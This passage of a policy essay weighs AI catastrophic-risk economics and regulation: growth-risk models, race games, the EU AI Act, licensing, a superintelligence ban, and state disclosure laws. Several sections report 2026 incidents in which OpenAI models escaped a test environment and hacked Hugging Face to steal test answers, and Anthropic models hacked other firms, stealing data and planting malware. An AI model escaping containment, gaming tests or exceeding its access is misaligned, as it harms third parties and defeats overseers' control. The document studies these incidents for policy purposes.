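|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Doubled | None (ζ = 0) | 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Doubled | Doubles (ζ = 1) | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| Doubled | Quadruples (ζ = 2) | 10 | 2% | 18.3% |

The gain from speed disappears when ζ is 1 and becomes a loss above that. A good policy response can raise this threshold, because a single precaution may cover several dangers. Monitoring wastewater, for instance, helps against viruses from every laboratory. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula gives too much weight to shared protection.

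Nobody knows the value of ζ for frontier AI, but it could be above 1, because a company that halves the time between models may also halve the time it spends testing each one. Each step would then be more dangerous as well as earlier. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". But they also say that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. Web Smith quotes that passage in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), but then tells his business readers that risk "is outrun".

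The argument also assumes that everything relevant speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard equals the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where the divisor represents protective policies and tools that improve at a rate independent of technology's growth. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the accumulated hazard is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the accumulated hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI could follow this pattern if models improve much faster than the institutions that deal with them.

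Accelerationists who cite the paper to oppose regulation misread it. Growth reduces risk in the model partly because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it, "it hastens the day when regulation is severe". They say their work does not support Andreessen's opposition to heavy AI regulation. According to Pethokoukis, Aschenbrenner has also warned that an international race to superintelligence would be extremely risky.

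### How much risk prosperity is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much danger people should accept in return for becoming richer. In the first model of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. The expected loss from an extra year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is 10%, so the risk is worth taking. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12%, and society should shut the AI down immediately.

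Even at a 1% yearly extinction risk, society should eventually stop running the AI, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and the useful result is how much the answer changes when he varies them.

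He also considers a single gamble in which AI either makes people infinitely rich immediately or causes extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life, and the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below about 7%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. If AI delivers 10% growth and doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable one-off risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, because years of life gained can directly offset years of life lost. This result supports the argument of those who hope AI will cure diseases, but only if the cures come from the same systems that create the danger.

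Jones's conclusions differ from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mainly because he treats a world without advanced AI as safe from extinction, whereas they think humanity already faces serious dangers that technology might remove. In Jones's first model, the total risk depends on how far society goes with AI, not on how fast it gets there. Someone who fears pandemics and nuclear war more than AI will find Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model more convincing. Jones leaves out spending on safety and acknowledges that it might be best to wait until research has reduced the risk. He has since written a paper on how much to spend, which he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

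### Who will build the fix, and who will use it

A technical fix protects people only if someone pays for it and others adopt it. Another of Nielsen's objections to d/acc is that safety is often a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they have paid, so everyone has a reason to let someone else pay. A café owner who installs air filters pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people her customers would have infected later. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, and he asks how the market needs to change to make safety profitable.

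The objection is weaker for some kinds of alignment research, since companies can sell the more controllable coding assistants that Bryan and Teodoridis have in mind. Customers have less reason to pay for research into whether a much more powerful future model might deceive its makers.

Greater wealth does not solve the problem either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's society buys more safety as it grows richer because a single planner counts the benefits to everybody. The café owner may get richer too, but she still has little reason to count the benefits to strangers. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2020) recalls that Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, made a similar criticism of Aschenbrenner's first draft, objecting that it treated policy as one collective decision by the whole world and so left out rivalry between countries. Trammell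 and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefits of growth.

Rivalry can also keep companies from giving safety research the time it needs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology. In one outcome, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of what is safe and waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. In another, both firms race because each expects the other to. They may race even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop their technology. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this delay hopelessly inadequate.

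Buterin accepts that many of the defences he wants will not earn enough to cover their costs. His latest proposal for funding them is "deep funding", in which jurors compare pairs of projects and judge which contributed more to a third. AI models then extend those judgments to thousands of other projects, and the jurors' answers serve as a check on the models. Deep funding could direct money to obscure but essential software, though someone still has to provide the funds.

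### Liability and an emergency brake

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that his defences might only be ready in fifty years, while many people in AI safety expected superintelligence much sooner. In 2025 he responded by proposing two legal measures.

He would start with liability, mostly for people who use AI, because they decide what it does. Some users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for the companies that develop models or offer them as a service. More unusually, he suggests that owners of equipment be liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. A hospital with badly outdated software would then have a strong financial reason to replace it, though it might also have to pay for a crime that began with somebody else's model.

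If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. Approval would cover every such chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own armed forces. Ordinary laptops would keep working, and the system would place little burden on developers until an emergency.

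Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, since he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today. They are meant to allow time to build better defences. But a cut of that size would deprive safety researchers of most of their computing power, whereas the safest plans in Gan's model give them more. Governments would have to either exempt some safety research and decide whom to trust with the exemption, or rely on research that needs few chips. They would also have to agree on the system and install it before the emergency, at a time when, as Buterin observes, the world is becoming less cooperative.

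## The case for binding rules before release

Buterin would use his emergency brake only at a critical moment. Supporters of advance rules want governments to act sooner, before a developer releases a dangerous model, because some damage is permanent.

### Harm that nobody can undo or see coming

A court can make a developer pay for a hospital's ruined computers, but no payment helps a patient who died because a cyberattack delayed an operation. A developer also cannot recall a dangerous model once criminals have stolen it or the public has downloaded it. A mistaken delay is usually easier to correct, since the developer can release the model a few months later. Delay can also lead to deaths, as Andreessen warns, so the case for binding rules before release is strongest when the worst plausible harm far exceeds the benefits of having the model a few months earlier.

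Outsiders also struggle to judge whether a model is safe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that a contractor's mistake had put one of its test environments online months before, and that its models had then hacked three other companies. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and nobody noticed at the time.

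Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They write that Boeing does not decide alone whether a new aircraft is ready to fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their own clinical trials. The article promotes a bill that would license private verifiers, and Freedman's organisation favours that bill. Their complaint also supports stricter rules, because customers cannot reward careful companies without knowing which ones are careful.

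### Why each developer has a reason to rush

Suppose two developers are close to finishing equally powerful models. Each can be cautious and test for several more months, or rush. If both are cautious, each earns 3. If only one rushes, it wins most of the customers and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both rush, they split the market but suffer more accidents, and each earns 2. The table shows one developer's earnings.

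| The developer's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 3 | 1 |
| Rush, with no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Rush, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, a developer earns 1 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With a penalty of 2 for rushing, a developer earns 1 more by being cautious, whatever its rival does. Both are then cautious and earn 3, and neither pays the penalty. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for a rule that restricts it.

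The game assumes only two players, someone who can enforce the penalty, and an enforcer who can see who rushed. The penalty may fail if the last assumption doesn't hold. If regulators catch only 40% of rushers, a penalty of 2 reduces a rusher's payoff by 0.8 on average, which is less than the 1 it gains by rushing. The penalty would have to exceed 2.5 to deter rushing. Rules that require developers to report their tests can therefore support a penalty, even if the reports themselves prevent no accidents.

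Whether the earnings are realistic also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn more in each round than two careful ones, but run a risk of losing everything that builds up over the race. Two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each, while two who are always reckless can expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of that loss. The careful pair does better only if p is above about 13%. Below that, developers would have no shared interest in a rule, and the case for one would rest on harm to outsiders such as the hospital's patients, whom neither game includes.

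Companies that watch each other over time may also restrain themselves. In the more hopeful outcome of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally advanced firms both pause while their models are only a little ahead of what safety research can support. But they race once their models are far ahead of it, so voluntary restraint would fail when the danger was greatest.

### The EU's AI Act: duties without a permit

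The European Union has adopted a fairly mild form of advance rule. Developers do not need permission to release a model, but they have legal duties before and after release. These duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a later delay to other parts of the AI Act left them in place.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every developer of a general-purpose model: to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the possibility of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities, have further duties. The main ones are listed on the *Article 55* page of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that hosts the Act's text. These developers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave,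 and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety part of the EU's code of practice assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it.

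The code offers developers a detailed but voluntary way to meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta was the most prominent company that had not by May 2026, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the code that would apply to a model capable of attacking hospitals. The developer first defines measurable levels of dangerous ability and describes the safeguards each level would require. It then tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold the model back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

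By the time of release, the developer must give a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to justify the decision to proceed and include the relevant test results. A developer acting in good faith may send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. If criminals use the model in a serious cyberattack, the developer must report the incident within five days of learning that the model was involved, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

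This makes the developer think about hospitals before release, but also lets it decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer must justify that limit, but sets it under the same commercial pressure as in the two-developer game. Officials may receive the full report too late to study it before customers start using the model.

Official standards give companies stronger legal protection than the code does. If a developer follows a European harmonised standard, a technical standard adopted at the Commission's request, the law presumes that it has met the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but without the presumption. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The presumption gives companies a good reason to adopt a standard without forcing them to, and it gives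 the standard's writers great influence over how much care is enough.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

For the first year the Commission could not punish developers who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model, and require a developer to reduce its risks. Christoph notes that an examination can include access to source code. If a developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. It can also restrict sales of a model, or have the model withdrawn or recalled, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.

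The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A company could still gain from rushing a release if the extra profit exceeded the fine, so losing access to the European market is probably the greater threat.

The European Commission has started cautiously. It calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It made its first regulatory move under the Act in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

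In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's break-ins, including whether any victims were in the EU. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

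It may have trouble proving that the Act covers these incidents, because both companies' models escaped during tests and the Act exempts models used for research before they go on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the law applies to such research. Freedman and Hadfield write that one of the OpenAI models involved was already available to the public, which may make it harder for OpenAI to rely on the exemption.

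### Licensing on the model of medicines

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would have to convince an agency that its model was safe enough, and the agency could stop a release by withholding approval. Regulators would not have to catch a developer afterwards for rushing, which would remove much of the detection problem from the two-developer game.

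*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for licensing frontier models if they began to threaten public safety severely enough. It considered deployment licences, which a developer would need before releasing a model widely, and development licences, which would apply earlier. It considered the earlier licence because thieves can steal a model before release, and because companies often use new models internally or let paid testers try them. The 2026 break-ins support this concern, since a licence needed only for release would not have prevented accidents during testing. But an agency issuing development licences could not test a model that did not exist yet, so it would have to judge the company's security and plans instead.

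Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed approval scheme, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, told senators "we need a licensing regime". Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that to obtain a licence, developers should have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality and use of their data, and report harmful incidents. The regulator would also be able to audit applicants.

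The idea briefly returned to favour in the White House. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), officials were considering a formal government role in vetting all new models in May 2026, though some wanted the government to have early access without the power to block a release. The advocacy group Encode quotes Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, as saying models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

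President Trump's order of 2 June was much weaker. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

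The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an approval agency would probably punish companies that politicians dislike, and that this danger is especially high for AI because people use it to express ideas. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons and letting developers appeal to a court. Some danger would remain because officials would still have to decide whether ambiguous test results were good enough.

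### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

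During the pause, the law would block new advanced models, and afterwards the agency would decide what could proceed. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

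According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, say none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. The two-developer game suggests why such promises are hard to keep, since a company that pauses alone gives its rival the best possible result.

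A ban needs a clear definition of what it forbids. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes in superintelligence any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is so broad that a prosecutor might argue that existing models already meet it, and it makes no exception for systems that people can reliably control.

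The length of the pause is uncertain too. Congress would have to create, fund and staff the agency before it could write any rules, so opponents could prolong the pause by delaying the agency's budget. When the sponsors announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

### Whether officials know enough

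All these rules need officials who understand frontier models, and critics doubt governments can find them. AI companies can pay more and hire faster, and their engineers work with new models long before regulators see them. Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced and says even fewer independent specialists are qualified to test frontier models.

Governments can recruit such people if they change how they hire. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the code, the experts who led the code's drafting cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. It attracted specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, sometimes in California, offering unusually high pay for a government job and hiring quickly. The institute does not enforce regulations, however, so its success does not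 show that such experts can police the companies they came from.

The same experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts and a scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

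Officials need less expertise to check a developer's work than to repeat it. The EU's code requires companies to run the tests, explain their methods and supply samples of the results, much as drug companies pay for their own trials. An inspector who doesn't know how to build a model can still notice that a company never tested whether it could escape from its test environment. Officials need more skill to decide whether to approve a model, because an agency that must say yes or no can't just ask for another report when the evidence is unclear. A shortage of experts is therefore a more serious objection to licensing than to the EU's system.

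### Whether developers would go elsewhere

Another objection is that strict rules in one country will drive developers to another. The EU has tried to prevent this by applying its rules to any company that offers a model in its market, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission explains. A developer that moved its laboratory from Paris to Singapore would have the same duties unless it stopped selling to Europeans.

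Companies may be reluctant to leave a market over regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if regulation became too strict. OpenAI stayed and later signed the code. This is only one case, and the final rules were mild enough for most large developers to accept. A much stricter licensing system might lead some to withhold their best models from Europe.

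Market access offers less protection against a foreign rival that does not need the regulated country's customers. In the two-developer game, if a penalty applies only to the American company and its Chinese rival rushes, the American company still does best by being cautious, but it earns 1 while its rival earns 4. Without the penalty, both would rush and earn 2 each. The rule makes one developer more careful but gives the other a large advantage, which is why opponents of regulation so often mention China.

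Abiri replies that such an advantage would not last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that a country that gave up safety rules for speed would soon lose its lead. But a narrow gap also means that even a short pause could let a rival get ahead. His argument is more convincing as a case that a lead is fragile than that it is worthless. Someone who thinks the first country to build a very powerful system will gain a permanent advantage has little reason to accept his argument.

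*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in a country's interest. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The paper argues that advocates of racing overestimate its benefits, and that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, the countries' choices in the game are not independent, and a country that rushes should expect to earn 2 rather than 4.

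Even then, each country would want some assurance that the other was being cautious. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. An agreement would need ways to detect secret development and some consequence for cheating, because regulators cannot fine a foreign government as they can a company.

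## The case for targeted regulation and disclosure laws

A law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents needs far fewer expert officials than a licensing agency does. Legislators can also pass it without first agreeing on how safe a model has to be. Supporters think a few such duties could provide much of the benefit of heavier rules at a much lower cost. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind since September 2025.

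### Whether innovation and regulation conflict

In *The Dual Imperative* (2024), Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive now at the Harvard Kennedy School, describes a debate between "accelerationists", who want AI to advance without restraint, and "doomers", who want a slowdown and exhaustive rules before release. He calls this a false choice.

He thinks containing catastrophic risks will take new inventions, because engineers have not solved alignment for today's language models. One of his candidates is the liquid neural network, an MIT design that keeps adapting after its initial training and makes its decisions easier to inspect. He acknowledges that such designs still have drawbacks, including trouble working at scale.

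Somebody then has to pay for the research and put the results into products. Carvão argues that the funding depends on policy and the adoption on incentives. Regulation could give companies a reason to adopt a safer design even when it costs more to run and mainly benefits others. He adds that regulation can protect innovation by helping to prevent a catastrophe, which would cause a public backlash that might deprive people of AI's benefits.

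He has less evidence that regulation creates the incentive. He argues that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's draft rules for generative AI all give companies financial reasons to invest in safety, but he does not identify a developer that adopted a safer design because of them. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order. A duty to test models might lead developers to run more tests on existing designs rather than adopt safer ones.

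Carvão also warns against repeating what happened with social media, when US law shielded platforms from liability for what their users posted. But he accepts that similar problems appeared around the world, and that people may not have been able to foresee them all. The comparison is a good reason to watch a new technology closely, though it does not show which rules would have worked.

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, compares two opposite policies in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, a 2026 article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. They are the AI Act and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Herbosch concludes that each would defeat its own aims.

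His main complaint about the AI Act concerns its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The Act sets separate requirements for accuracy, human oversight and explainability, whereas a court hearing a negligence case would weigh them together. American courts often use a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose extra human oversight would cost $100,000 and prevent a 1% chance of a $1 million injury. The expected harm is only $10,000, so the company would not be negligent for leaving it out, but the Act might require it anyway. A system outside the high-risk category could escape the requirement even if it did more damage. And because the Act does not replace existing liability and discrimination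 law, a company that complies with it can still lose in court.

A ban on state AI laws would fail differently. Judges would still have to apply older laws to AI, slowly and state by state, so companies would face much of the legal confusion that the ban's supporters wanted to prevent. Anyone injured by an AI system would still struggle to prove what went wrong inside it.

Herbosch recommends what he calls a Pareto principle, after the rule of thumb that a small part of the effort often produces most of the result. Regulators would begin with cheap procedural duties, such as recording how a model performed in tests, and add stricter rules only where existing law has a gap. He thinks SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models come close to this. But his argument is a legal analysis of liability and discrimination, so it does not establish how much this approach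 would help with catastrophic risks, where good test records may come too late to help the victims.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives seat belts as a historical example of safety without much sacrifice. US regulators estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades, and they don't make cars less useful. Some AI safeguards are less convenient. For example, a model that refuses to look for flaws in hospital software hinders the hospital's own security staff as well as criminals. Disclosure is more like the seat belt, because it doesn't limit what the model can do and companies already have much of the information.

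### What "targeted" means

Governor Gavin Newsom of California requested that report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse any legislation, but they advised legislators to choose thresholds that match their purpose.

A law can protect startups from paperwork by exempting companies with few employees or little revenue. But a company's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is, and an attack on a hospital is no less harmful because a small firm built the model used in it.

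A law based on capability could cover any model that scores highly on tests of finding software flaws. Such tests measure the danger more directly than computing power does, but developers can run them only once the model exists, so the results cannot trigger duties at the start of training. Legislators have therefore relied on computing power, which developers can estimate in advance. A threshold based on computing power misses models that reach the same ability with less computing, and it may cover some large models that pose little danger.

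Other laws target a particular use of AI. Illinois, for example, forbids employers to use AI in employment decisions if the result is discriminatory, and requires them to tell applicants and employees when they use it for those decisions. Such a law applies to companies that buy AI as well as those that develop it. It does little to stop criminals, such as those using a model to attack a hospital, because they would not disclose what they were doing.

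Finally, legislators can target a type of harm. The three state laws focus on catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. If a model helped 40 criminals each attack a different hospital, and each attack seriously injured two patients, 80 people would be hurt without any one incident reaching the threshold.

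The states combine several of these approaches. Their laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and apply the main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This keeps the number of regulated companies small but leaves out smaller developers, more efficient models and harms that build up across many incidents.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

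SB 53 began as a narrower bill and became a general disclosure law through amendments in July 2025. Those amendments drew on the expert report, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill that September, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that he described it as a blueprint for other states. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December and later amended it to match California's law more closely. On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

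Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to all three laws. A large developer has to publish a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. In it, the developer explains what level of dangerous ability would concern it, how it would reduce the danger, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a report on the model's intended uses, the developer's risk assessments, and any part outsiders played in those assessments.

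The laws differ more in what happens when something goes wrong. The comparison below relies mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and, for Illinois, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
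| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees, not contractors | No comparable provisions | For employees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
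| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |

The penalties are small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, while the EU could fine the same company €15 million. Lawyers disagree about how often a state could impose the penalty. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads the stated amounts as caps on the total penalty for an incident, but the Future of Privacy Forum thinks a state might penalise several violations on the same day.

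An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took risk assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosures. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, however, supported the bill.

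The loss of protection for contractors could matter a great deal, because a contractor's mistake led to the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report dangerous breaches of company policy, even if the company has broken no law.

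### How disclosure could change behaviour

The tobacco industry shows what can happen without disclosure. By the 1950s independent researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed that it was harmful. The companies still paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' internal documents and led to a settlement requiring them to pay at least $200 billion over 25 years, but by then people had been smoking for decades without access to the companies' evidence.

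AI developers also know things that outsiders don't. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues scored major developers on how much they disclosed. The average scores were 47% for information about risks, 31% for what the developers did to reduce them and 15% for the effects of their models on society. Outside researchers cannot easily fill the gaps, because many companies' terms of service discourage independent safety tests.

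Buyers could use the published plans to choose between developers. A hospital chain might refuse to buy from a company whose plan didn't cover cyberattacks, which would give competing developers a reason to write better plans. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top". This depends on buyers who can judge a technical document and care about harm to outsiders, though most will probably care more about whether the model leaks their own records.

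Reports of near misses would be more useful, because catastrophes are too rare to show which developers are careful. In the earlier example, a careless developer has a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, the careless developer would average one near miss a year and the careful one would average one every ten years. A customer who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careless or careful would be about 94% sure it was careful after three years without a near miss, but only about 52% sure after ten years without a catastrophe.

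An insurer could also use those reports to charge the careless company more before a disaster happens. But the calculation assumes that companies notice and report everything. If the careless company reported only one near miss in ten, its record would look the same as the careful one's. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of underreporting even where reports are compulsory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Aviation regulators encourage reports by offering confidentiality and limited immunity from punishment.

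Courts could give the published plans more force. If a developer promised to withhold any model that could break into a hospital's network and then released one, the state could sue it for breaking its promise. The hospital could also cite the plan in a negligence case as evidence that the company knew of the danger and had identified a precaution. A company that had kept its promises would have a better defence.

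Legislators may benefit most from disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Disclosure can provide the evidence for a better decision later, but it will not help much if officials never analyse the reports or legislators ignore them. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's threshold each year, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

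### What the first year has shown

California's AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force for less than a year, and its clearest test so far exposed a gap. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose the incident.

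One possible reason is that legislators' amendments narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A model that escapes and steals test answers may injure nobody, but reports of such near misses would help people tell careful companies from careless ones. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

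The expert report recommended starting with a narrow definition, because too many reports can hide the important ones, and then reviewing the definition often and expanding it as officials learned more. The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to do so. Singer and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several people worked on both reports, so the second is not an independent assessment of the first, but they are willing to admit that the law needs improvement.

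Other reports may contain too little information to be worth collecting. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but criticises the requirement that large developers file quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even if nothing has changed. The summaries could become a formality unless officials analyse them and share what they learn. California requires this routine paperwork even though a model's escape and a real break-in fall outside its rules.

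### Whether publishing a plan is enough

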